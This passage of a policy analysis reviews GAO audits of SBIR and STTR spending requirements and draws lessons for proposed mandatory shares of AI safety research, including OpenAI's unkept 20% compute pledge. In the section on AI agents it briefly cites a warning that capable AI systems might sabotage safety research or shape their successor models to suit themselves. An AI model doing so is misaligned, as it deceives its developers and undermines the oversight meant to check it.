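| 2014 | 2.8% | 9 of 11 | 4 of 5 |
| 2015 | 2.9% | 8 of 9 with usable data | 4 of 4 with usable data |
| 2018 | 3.2% | 4 of 10 civilian agencies | Not given |

GAO's first audit in the series, published in 2013, covered 2006 to 2011. Over those six years, the 11 agencies met the SBIR minimum 40 times out of 66. Health and Human Services and Homeland Security met it every year, while Defense, NASA and Transportation met it in only two. (GAO's text also lists the Department of Education as meeting it in all six years, but its chart shows five.) Most agencies that missed the minimum in a given year were at least 5% short.

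The total shortfall over the six years was much smaller, at $80 million or 0.6%, with agencies spending $13.04 billion against a requirement of $13.12 billion. Defense fell $186 million short, but several other agencies spent more than required. Homeland Security exceeded its requirement by 29% and Education by 22%, though both programmes were small.

According to GAO, agencies together spent $82 million more than the required minimum in 2012, although three fell short. NASA missed the minimum by $9.0 million, Agriculture by $2.5 million and the Environmental Protection Agency by $0.2 million.

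The later results are less certain. GAO warned that for 2013 most agencies submitted budget figures instead of the amounts they had committed, the measure the law uses. For 2015, GAO could not judge Defense or the Environmental Protection Agency because neither supplied the required data. Since Defense accounts for about half of SBIR spending, the result of eight out of nine agencies covers only about half of the money.

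The 2018 count suggests that compliance got worse after the required share reached 3.2%, but it doesn't show how far the six other civilian agencies fell short. Defense, which the count excludes, fell about $80 million (5%) short in 2019.

### Why the base is hard to audit

Each agency calculates its own base, and an auditor cannot check the figure directly against an appropriations act, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Leaving a programme out of the base reduces the amount the agency must spend.

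The Department of Transportation left out the Federal Aviation Administration's research spending when it calculated its SBIR requirement. GAO asked both agencies for the legal authority for this, but neither supplied any. The exclusion reduced the department's requirement by $34.7 million over 2006–2011. At the 2.5% rate then in force, that implies the department left out about $1.4 billion of research spending.

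| 2006–2011 | As the department calculated it | With the aviation agency included |
|---|---|---|
| Required SBIR spending | $43 million | $77.7 million |
| Actual SBIR spending | $36 million | $36 million |
| Shortfall | $7 million (16%) | $41.7 million (54%) |

The department therefore spent less than half the required amount. GAO's six-year totals use the agencies' own calculations, so the true shortfall across the programme was larger than $80 million.

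The $1 billion threshold for STTR applies to a whole department, but two other departments mistakenly applied it to the agencies within them. Defense left out the Special Operations Command, and Health and Human Services left out the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, because each spent less than $1 billion on outside research. In 2012 the mistake reduced Defense's STTR requirement by about $9.3 million and Health and Human Services' by $1.2 million.

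Other exclusions are lawful but hard to check. Defense must exclude certain intelligence programmes, for example, but its report for 2012 did not list them. Agencies are supposed to name and explain every exclusion in a report to the SBA, but GAO found in 2014 that six of the 11 agencies had not fully done so.

Federally funded research and development centres add to the confusion. Universities, companies and other outside organizations run them for the government. Their staff are not agency employees, so the centres count as extramural for SBIR, but federal statisticians have reclassified them as intramural. If an agency spends $1 billion outside its own facilities and $400 million of that goes to these centres, the law requires $32 million for SBIR at today's 3.2%. Someone using the statisticians' definition would calculate only $19.2 million.

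The base also changes during the year. In 2012, NASA planned its programmes around an extramural budget of $5.5 billion, but the final figure was about $5.7 billion. The increase raised its SBIR and STTR requirements by about $6.3 million, too late for it to change its spending plans. When Congress passes budgets late, agencies estimate the base, and their methods differ. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, used its actual SBIR spending from the year before. NASA took the previous year's ratio of outside research to total research and applied it to the new budget.

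Even official figures can be inconsistent. In 2012, NSF appeared to have spent more on outside research ($5.111 billion) than its entire research budget ($5.101 billion), because only the first figure included commitments from earlier years' money.

Congress asked GAO what would happen if the percentage applied to all of an agency's research spending. Several programme managers said this would make the calculation simpler and more transparent. But at the 2012 rate, the total SBIR requirement would have risen from $2.15 billion to $3.58 billion. The requirement for NSF, which spends nearly all its research money outside the agency, would not have changed, while Commerce's would have gone from about $5 million to $27 million. Congress could have kept the total roughly the same by lowering the rate to 1.5%, though some agencies would still have had to spend more and others less.

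ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported after the 2015 audit that a group of agencies planned to propose a different way of calculating the spending requirement.

### Late spending and larger awards

The Small Business Act requires agencies to "expend" the minimum each year, but the SBA instructed them to "reserve" it. The Departments of Defense and Agriculture argued that they complied if they eventually spent everything they had reserved.

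Suppose an agency must spend $100 million in one year and $110 million in the next. It starts with nothing left over from earlier years, and spends 80% of each year's required amount in that year and the rest a year later. It therefore spends $80 million in the first year and $108 million in the second. The agency is $20 million short and then $2 million short by GAO's method, but complies in both years by Defense's.

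GAO found that the Department of Defense met the SBIR spending requirement in two of the six years from 2006 to 2011, but by the department's own method it complied in all six. GAO considers that method incorrect. An agency may carry money over, but it must still spend the minimum every year, using any legally available money, including money from earlier years.

Agencies can't always avoid delays in spending the required share. In fiscal 2011, many did not receive their final budgets until April, more than halfway through the year. The fiscal 2012 increase in the required share became law three months into the year, when some agencies had begun making awards. NASA officials said that a merger can make a company too large to qualify just before it receives an award. A manager with too little money left for a full award may also prefer to save it for the next year. That may be sensible, but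 an annual spending rule discourages it.

Agencies can also use up reserved money by making larger awards. Officials at one agency told GAO that they had raised award amounts for 2013 because of the higher spending requirement, and that they expected this to help them meet the minimum in future. SBA's *2015 SBIR and STTR Annual Report* has a separate table for awards that exceed the award-size guideline by more than 50%.

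Agencies may also have met the requirement by moving existing small contractors into SBIR. Brown and Turner report in Issues in Science and Technology that small firms' share of federal research had grown by only 0.3 percent, presumably meaning percentage points, when the set-aside reached 1.5%. If all the SBIR money had been additional funding for small firms, the increase should have been several times larger. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that agencies had switched firms that already won ordinary contracts to SBIR awards, but they do not trace individual contracts. A spending audit could not detect the switch, because the agency would have spent the required amount on eligible firms.

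Brown and Turner proposed letting any agency programme that spent at least 7.5% of its funds with small businesses withdraw its share from SBIR. The programme's managers would then have a reason to hire good small firms through ordinary contracts. SBIR itself might shrink, but small firms could receive more federal research money overall.

### Programmes that agencies did not set up

The Department of Agriculture's spending on outside research passed $1 billion in 2014, which required it to start an STTR programme, but it did not start one that year. At the 0.40% rate then in force, small firms missed out on at least $4 million. GAO partly blamed the SBA, whose guidance did not explain when an agency had to start a programme after crossing the threshold. The department has since set one up.

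Congress also required agencies to run a pilot programme to help firms commercialize their research. GAO reported in 2024 that only the Energy Department had set one up, and that the department had made seven awards from 2019 to 2024.

GAO responded to such failures mainly by making recommendations. It made 20 to the SBA and two other agencies between 2013 and May 2017, and by then they had implemented only about a third. By contrast, a firm that misses the minimum performance standards for repeat winners cannot submit new Phase I proposals for a year.

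The SBA supervised agencies loosely. Agencies have four months after receiving their budgets to explain how they calculated their base, which leaves the SBA time to correct mistakes. For 2012, the SBA let all 11 agencies submit these explanations late, most of them more than a year after the budgets became law. It had earlier told Congress, without giving reasons, that every agency had calculated its 2006 base properly, but GAO later found improper exclusions in that period. SBA officials said they had no way to enforce the deadline for agencies' annual data, so they began publishing a scorecard showing which agencies were late.

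### What the programme costs to run

Nobody knows how much agencies spend to run SBIR. The law has generally barred them from using SBIR money for administration, so they pay for it from other accounts and do not track the full cost. The Energy Department could report the cost of its small SBIR office, but not the cost of the 70 to 100 other employees who worked on the programme part-time. For 2012, agencies gave GAO partial estimates of $200,000 to $8 million each, which GAO could not verify.

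Reviewing proposals takes time that technical staff could spend on other research, and it makes the set-aside cost more than the awards alone.

Since 2013, agencies have been able to spend up to 3% of their SBIR money on new administrative work, such as outreach and fraud prevention. Six agencies spent $12.3 million in the first year, about a fifth of what they had planned, and seven spent $19.1 million in the second. Some officials said they could not fully use the money because it was temporary and limited to new activities, which made it hard to hire staff. These figures leave out the existing cost of running the programme.

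### What agency heads said about their other research

In 1986, Congress told GAO to ask agency heads how SBIR had affected their research. All 11 agencies with SBIR programmes replied, and GAO described the effects they reported as generally favourable. Most said SBIR had opened up new areas of research, put more emphasis on applying results, and led them to use small businesses more. Seven said SBIR helped them meet their research goals, for example by filling gaps in other programmes.

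The agency heads had reason to be positive, since they were commenting on a popular law for the Congress that set their budgets. They also described what SBIR had added, but to judge its overall effect, they would have needed to estimate what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

SBIR programme managers were less favourable when GAO asked them about basing the 2012 requirement on total research spending. Several welcomed the chance to fund more projects, because they usually received more proposals than they could afford. But most said the extra money would have to come from their agencies' other research, and that the drawbacks could outweigh the benefits.

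## What the record predicts for a required share of AI safety research

US law does not appear to require any AI developer to spend a fixed share of its research on safety. Several researchers and at least one state legislator have proposed such a rule, and OpenAI once made a similar voluntary promise. SBIR applies to public agencies, which choose among outside firms that want the money, while an AI rule would apply to companies that would spend the money mostly on their own staff and computers.

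### Who has proposed a share

The best-known figure comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They also called for binding rules on other matters, such as incident reporting, but didn't propose a law to enforce the one-third share.

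The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes a more detailed plan in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to give a minimum share of their compute, the processing power used to train and run models, to safety research. The minimum would start at about 5% and rise to about 25% if the early results were good. Developers could also donate compute to non-profit safety groups. A separate rule would reserve about 70% for outside customers, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable. The group worked on the ideas for about a week and calls them tentative.

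California state senator Josh Becker has written a Frontier AI Safety Act. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), major developers would have to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW does not give the percentage.

Other proposals would support safety research without a permanent quota. The think tank IFP would wait until automated AI research passed a risk threshold, then give companies incentives to move resources into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. According to congress.wiki's summary, a House bill of December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences design a grant programme for safe AI. This programme would be much closer to SBIR, because a public funder would choose among applicants.

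Existing laws on advanced AI do not require a set share of spending to go to safety research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under California's law, none of which is a spending share. In Congress, the bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would use measures such as audits and shutdown controls. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic that would require testing, published safety plans and outside evaluators.

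### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which would spend four years researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team never received the promised compute, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to *Fortune* (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. By the time of these reports, OpenAI had disbanded the team, after both of its leaders resigned.

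These accounts rely on anonymous sources. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, gives a later figure of 1% to 2% of compute for the team. OpenAI has since described its promise as covering AI safety in general, which would let it count work by other teams.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The difference is larger than it sounds, because AI companies' compute grows quickly. A company that had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply every year would have 1,500 units in total over four years.

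| Reading of the pledge (invented figures) | Compute for safety over four years |
|---|---|
| 5% of the original supply each year | 20 units |
| 5% of each year's supply | 75 units |
| 20% of each year's supply | 300 units |

The company could deliver 20 units and claim to have kept its word, while its researchers expected 300.

A law would probably direct money to safety research more reliably than a voluntary promise. SBIR agencies, which faced regular audits, often missed their annual minimum but, by their own calculations, came close to the required total. OpenAI's promise had no agreed measure, and nobody outside the company had the power to check it.

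### A bigger share and a limited pool of good projects

If the law suddenly made developers spend several times as much on safety, they could run short of good projects, as the National Cancer Institute did in 1993.

In this invented example, a developer spends $3 billion a year on R&D, and each safety project costs $5 million. The developer funds the best projects first. It has 30 excellent ones, worth $20 million each to society, and 90 good ones, worth $8 million each. The rest are weak, worth $1 million each.

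| Required share | Projects funded | Cost | Benefit | Average benefit per project | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | $150 million | $600 million | $20 million | $450 million |
| 10% | 60 | $300 million | $840 million | $14 million | $540 million |
| 20% | 120 | $600 million | $1.32 billion | $11 million | $720 million |
| One third | 200 | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | $7 million | $400 million |

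At a 20% share, the developer funds all its good projects. Raising the share to a third adds 80 weak projects, which cost $400 million and bring only $80 million in benefits. The average project still looks worthwhile because it costs $5 million and brings $7 million in benefits, but society would have been better off with the original 5% share.

If there were 170 good projects instead of 90, a one-third share would be the best of the four options. Nobody has measured how many good projects real developers could start. Bengio and colleagues argue that many safety problems have received comparatively little work, which suggests that many good projects are available. They also think some problems may need breakthroughs, which may not come any sooner if the budget triples.

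The proposed jump to a third is also far outside SBIR's experience. A third is about ten times the current SBIR share, which Congress took more than three decades to reach. The National Cancer Institute recovered from its shortage within a year, partly by attracting more applicants. A single AI developer could likewise hire more safety researchers or pay outside groups. But if the law bound every large developer at once, they would all be trying to hire the same people.

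The amount set aside by a fixed percentage can also grow faster than the pool of projects, without any change in the law. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) presents an economist's model of a period of very rapid AI progress in which a developer's total compute doubles every six months. With a constant 5% share, safety compute would quadruple each year. Some of the increase would go into larger experiments, since testing a bigger model takes more compute, but the rest would need new projects.

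A rapid increase in funding would very likely lower the quality of the weakest funded projects, as long as money grows faster than the supply of researchers and ideas. There is very little basis for predicting how far quality would fall, or at what required percentage it would start to fall.

SBIR's history favours raising the share in steps, but Gan gives a reason to put more compute into safety early. In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, so what researchers learn in the first months protects more of the period than what they learn in the last. Gan therefore finds that the ratio of safety compute taken from customers to compute customers keep should be highest near the beginning. In one scenario, allocating compute this way cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though these figures come from assumed risks and are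 not estimates of the real danger.

Gan's result may not hold if safety research is quickly becoming more productive, as could well be the case when a field has few good projects now but is adding them fast. The choice between an early surge and a gradual increase therefore depends largely on how well safety researchers could use extra compute today. The AI Futures Project's plan to start near 5%, check the results and then go higher is a sensible way to find out, though it would lose time if there were already enough good projects to use a larger share.

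### Whether AI agents would deepen the pool

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, might let a few researchers run many more projects. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, the questions were about AI research in general, and newer agents may do better.

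If the pattern holds, a developer whose engineers were too busy to build safety experiments could use agents to run more of them. But a developer short of people who can choose a good question, or tell whether an answer is right, would mostly get more results to check. Gan used Anthropic's Claude in a supporting role, to derive and check the paper's algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked all the output.

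Agents would make a compute quota easier to meet, because a developer could run thousands of them at once. An auditor would see the required compute going into safety research, whether or not anyone learned much from it. The AI Futures Project warns that more capable systems might sabotage AI research or shape the next model to suit themselves. The work of the agents best able to add good safety projects may therefore need the most careful checking.

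Agents will probably increase the number of projects a developer can carry out faster than they increase the number worth carrying out. Confidence in this prediction is low to moderate, and a few successful tests on open-ended safety questions would overturn it.

### What counts as safety, and a share of what

The Department of Transportation reduced its SBIR requirement by excluding aviation research from the base, the amount from which the required share is calculated. AI proposals differ in the kind of base they use. Bengio and colleagues use R&D budgets, while the AI Futures Project uses all compute, including compute used to serve customers.

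Gan's model has a reference developer that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. These are assumptions, but they allow a rough conversion between the proposals.

| Rule | Safety as a share of all compute | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's reference developer | 5% | 9% |
| A third of research, with customers keeping 45% | 18% | 33% |
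| A quarter of all compute, with customers keeping 45% | 25% | 45% |
| A quarter of all compute, with customers getting 70% | 25% | 83% |

The "quarter" in the last row is therefore far stricter than the "third" in the second row. The comparison treats compute as the whole research budget, though that budget also includes salaries. A developer could meet a spending rule by spending more on salaries, and a compute rule by running larger experiments.

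An SBIR agency could reduce its obligation mainly by shrinking the research budget to which the percentage applied. An AI developer could also count more of its existing work as safety research. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may both prevent accidents and increase sales. A developer could move such work into its safety budget and report a share of 15% instead of 5% without starting any new projects. Brown and Turner suspected that SBIR agencies had relabelled ordinary contracts in much the same way.

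The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, since companies know more than regulators do and most research will probably be a mixture. It proposes making developers publish the results and, by default, the code from all research run on their safety compute. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. But a company afraid of exposing its best methods might run its safety experiments on older systems, where the findings matter less. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, and auditors would decide further requests case by case.

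Even honest safety work can speed up AI development. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% safety share would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. Its plan leaves only 5% for direct capabilities work, so this side effect would double the effective amount. Gan finds that committing to a constant safety share before knowing how safety research works does little harm in most of the cases tested, but not when safety work has such side effects.

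Auditors could limit relabelling if they could see how the company uses its compute. Illinois will require annual independent safety audits, which Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls a first in the United States. No current California law requires developers to undergo an audit, and the state's compulsory register of AI auditors doesn't start until 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

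Penalties would matter too. California's existing AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine would hardly deter the developer in the invented example, which would save $30 million by falling one percentage point short of the required share.

Disputes over the base are the safest prediction from SBIR, and they are very likely if developers calculate their own share. They should be milder if the law defines both safety research and total research in advance and auditors can inspect the underlying records.

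### Who chooses the questions, and at what stage

The Air Force's open topics did better than its conventional ones, which may suggest that a safety law should avoid telling researchers what to study. A detailed list of approved projects could produce work that satisfies the list but helps nobody, especially in a field that changes within months.

But leaving the choice to a developer differs from running an open topic, in which the Air Force, which might use the product, still decides which firms' ideas to fund. Under a safety rule, the same company could propose the project, approve it and judge the result. It might favour research that protects its sales over research that could show its newest model to be dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by naming broad subjects and letting outside researchers propose some of the projects. Bengio and colleagues' list, which includes robustness,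 interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and tests for dangerous capabilities, is about broad enough.

The Air Force finding therefore supports only a low-confidence prediction that letting researchers choose their own questions will improve safety research. The prediction should hold best where researchers know about problems the funder has missed and someone other than the developer helps select the work.

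Small early awards had more effect than larger later ones at the Energy Department, but not in Europe. Neither result translates directly to safety research, where early work may be a researcher testing an idea with a few small experiments. A rule that counts compute would give a developer little credit for such work and a great deal for running large systems.

Some safety work needs huge amounts of compute just to run. The AI Futures Project gives the example of monitoring a company's models more closely while they operate. Monitoring may be well worth doing, but if it counts towards a research minimum, a developer could fill most of the quota by monitoring more of its ordinary traffic. SBIR agencies sometimes used up reserved money in a similar way, by making larger awards. A compute minimum would therefore push safety work towards whatever uses the most compute for the least management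 time, unless the law separates research from routine operation (moderate confidence).

### Specialists in meeting the quota

SBIR's repeat winners are good at competing for awards. A developer that spends its safety money on its own staff holds no competition, so this finding mostly doesn't transfer. The nearest equivalent would be an internal team whose job is to produce research that auditors accept. Such a team might do excellent work, but its managers would have reason to prefer projects that are easy to classify as safety research. This prediction is low-confidence because SBIR offers no direct example.

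Repeat winners are more likely if the money goes to groups outside the company. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, developers could meet the minimum by donating compute to non-profit groups, and a few groups might become expert at winning these donations. The House bill's grant programme could have the same effect. If funders held regular competitions with similar rules, specialists in winning them would appear (moderate to high confidence). The SBIR record also suggests caution about excluding such specialists, because some frequent winners had skills and equipment that newcomers lacked.

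### Counting research that has no buyer

SBIR's supporters can cite sales as evidence of large returns, but a safety project may have nothing to sell. If the project prevents an accident, there may be no event to record. Other developers may also use a published method without paying for it.

Developers would still have to publish their investment under Becker's bill and their results under the AI Futures Project's proposal. Reporters and legislators could then compare developers by money, compute or number of papers. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on a count of publications to show that safety research is neglected. Such counts help show whether a field is growing, but a company can increase them by splitting one study into three papers.

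If the law required only spending and activity, countable outputs would very likely be used as a substitute for value. A better approach would be for the regulator to have independent experts score a sample of projects, including those that just made a developer's funding cutoff and those that just missed it. The scores would show whether a higher required share was likely to add good work, as the National Cancer Institute's scores did. Safety methods often come with claims about how a model will behave, so outsiders could also test some of these methods on models the researchers had not used.

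### Is SBIR simply the wrong comparison?

There is a serious case that SBIR is a poor guide to how a safety mandate would work. SBIR officials had reason to want good projects, and applicants wanted the money. A developer under a safety mandate may want to spend as little as possible, or to spend it on work it had already planned. SBIR also took only a small share of public research budgets, far less than a third. And no one expects a typical SBIR project, such as a new sensor, to prevent the loss of human control over AI. If one safety project in a thousand could do that, the quality of the average project, or even of the weakest, would be a poor reason to limit the budget.

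A safety rule may also displace a different kind of research than SBIR does. SBIR takes money from other research that presumably has some value. Some supporters of a safety minimum want developers to slow their work on more capable models, and the AI Futures Project notes that a high enough minimum could do this by itself. In the invented example, suppose each $5 million taken from capability research brought society another $5 million of benefit through greater safety. Each weak safety project would then be worth $6 million in total, slightly more than it cost, and a required share of one third would become the best of the four options.

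This case is partly right. The SBIR record doesn't show whether a required share of a third is better than a tenth, or how much risk an extra dollar of safety research removes. But the difference in motives strengthens some of the lessons from SBIR. Public agencies miscalculated their bases and left programmes out even though they had no profits to protect, and a company with competitors has more to gain from doing so.

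The argument that a required share would slow AI development supports a somewhat different policy. If the main benefit comes from doing less capability research, a legislator can limit that research directly, without defining safety. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers would achieve much of that limit. To justify a safety minimum, a legislator would still need a reason to believe that the required research is useful.

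The possibility of one enormous success is harder to dismiss. Sales from SBIR projects were also very uneven, and Energy Department officials' rankings barely predicted which leading applicants would do well. These findings support funding a wide range of plausible projects, including some that reviewers do not rank first. They give less support to paying for work that reviewers consider hopeless, or to letting each developer choose all of its own projects.

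The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a minimum of roughly 5% to 20%. GAO surveyed the quality of SBIR research in 1989 but did not repeat the survey after the larger increases in the set-aside. An AI regulator running a pilot could avoid that gap by having outsiders score the weakest funded projects before and after each increase.
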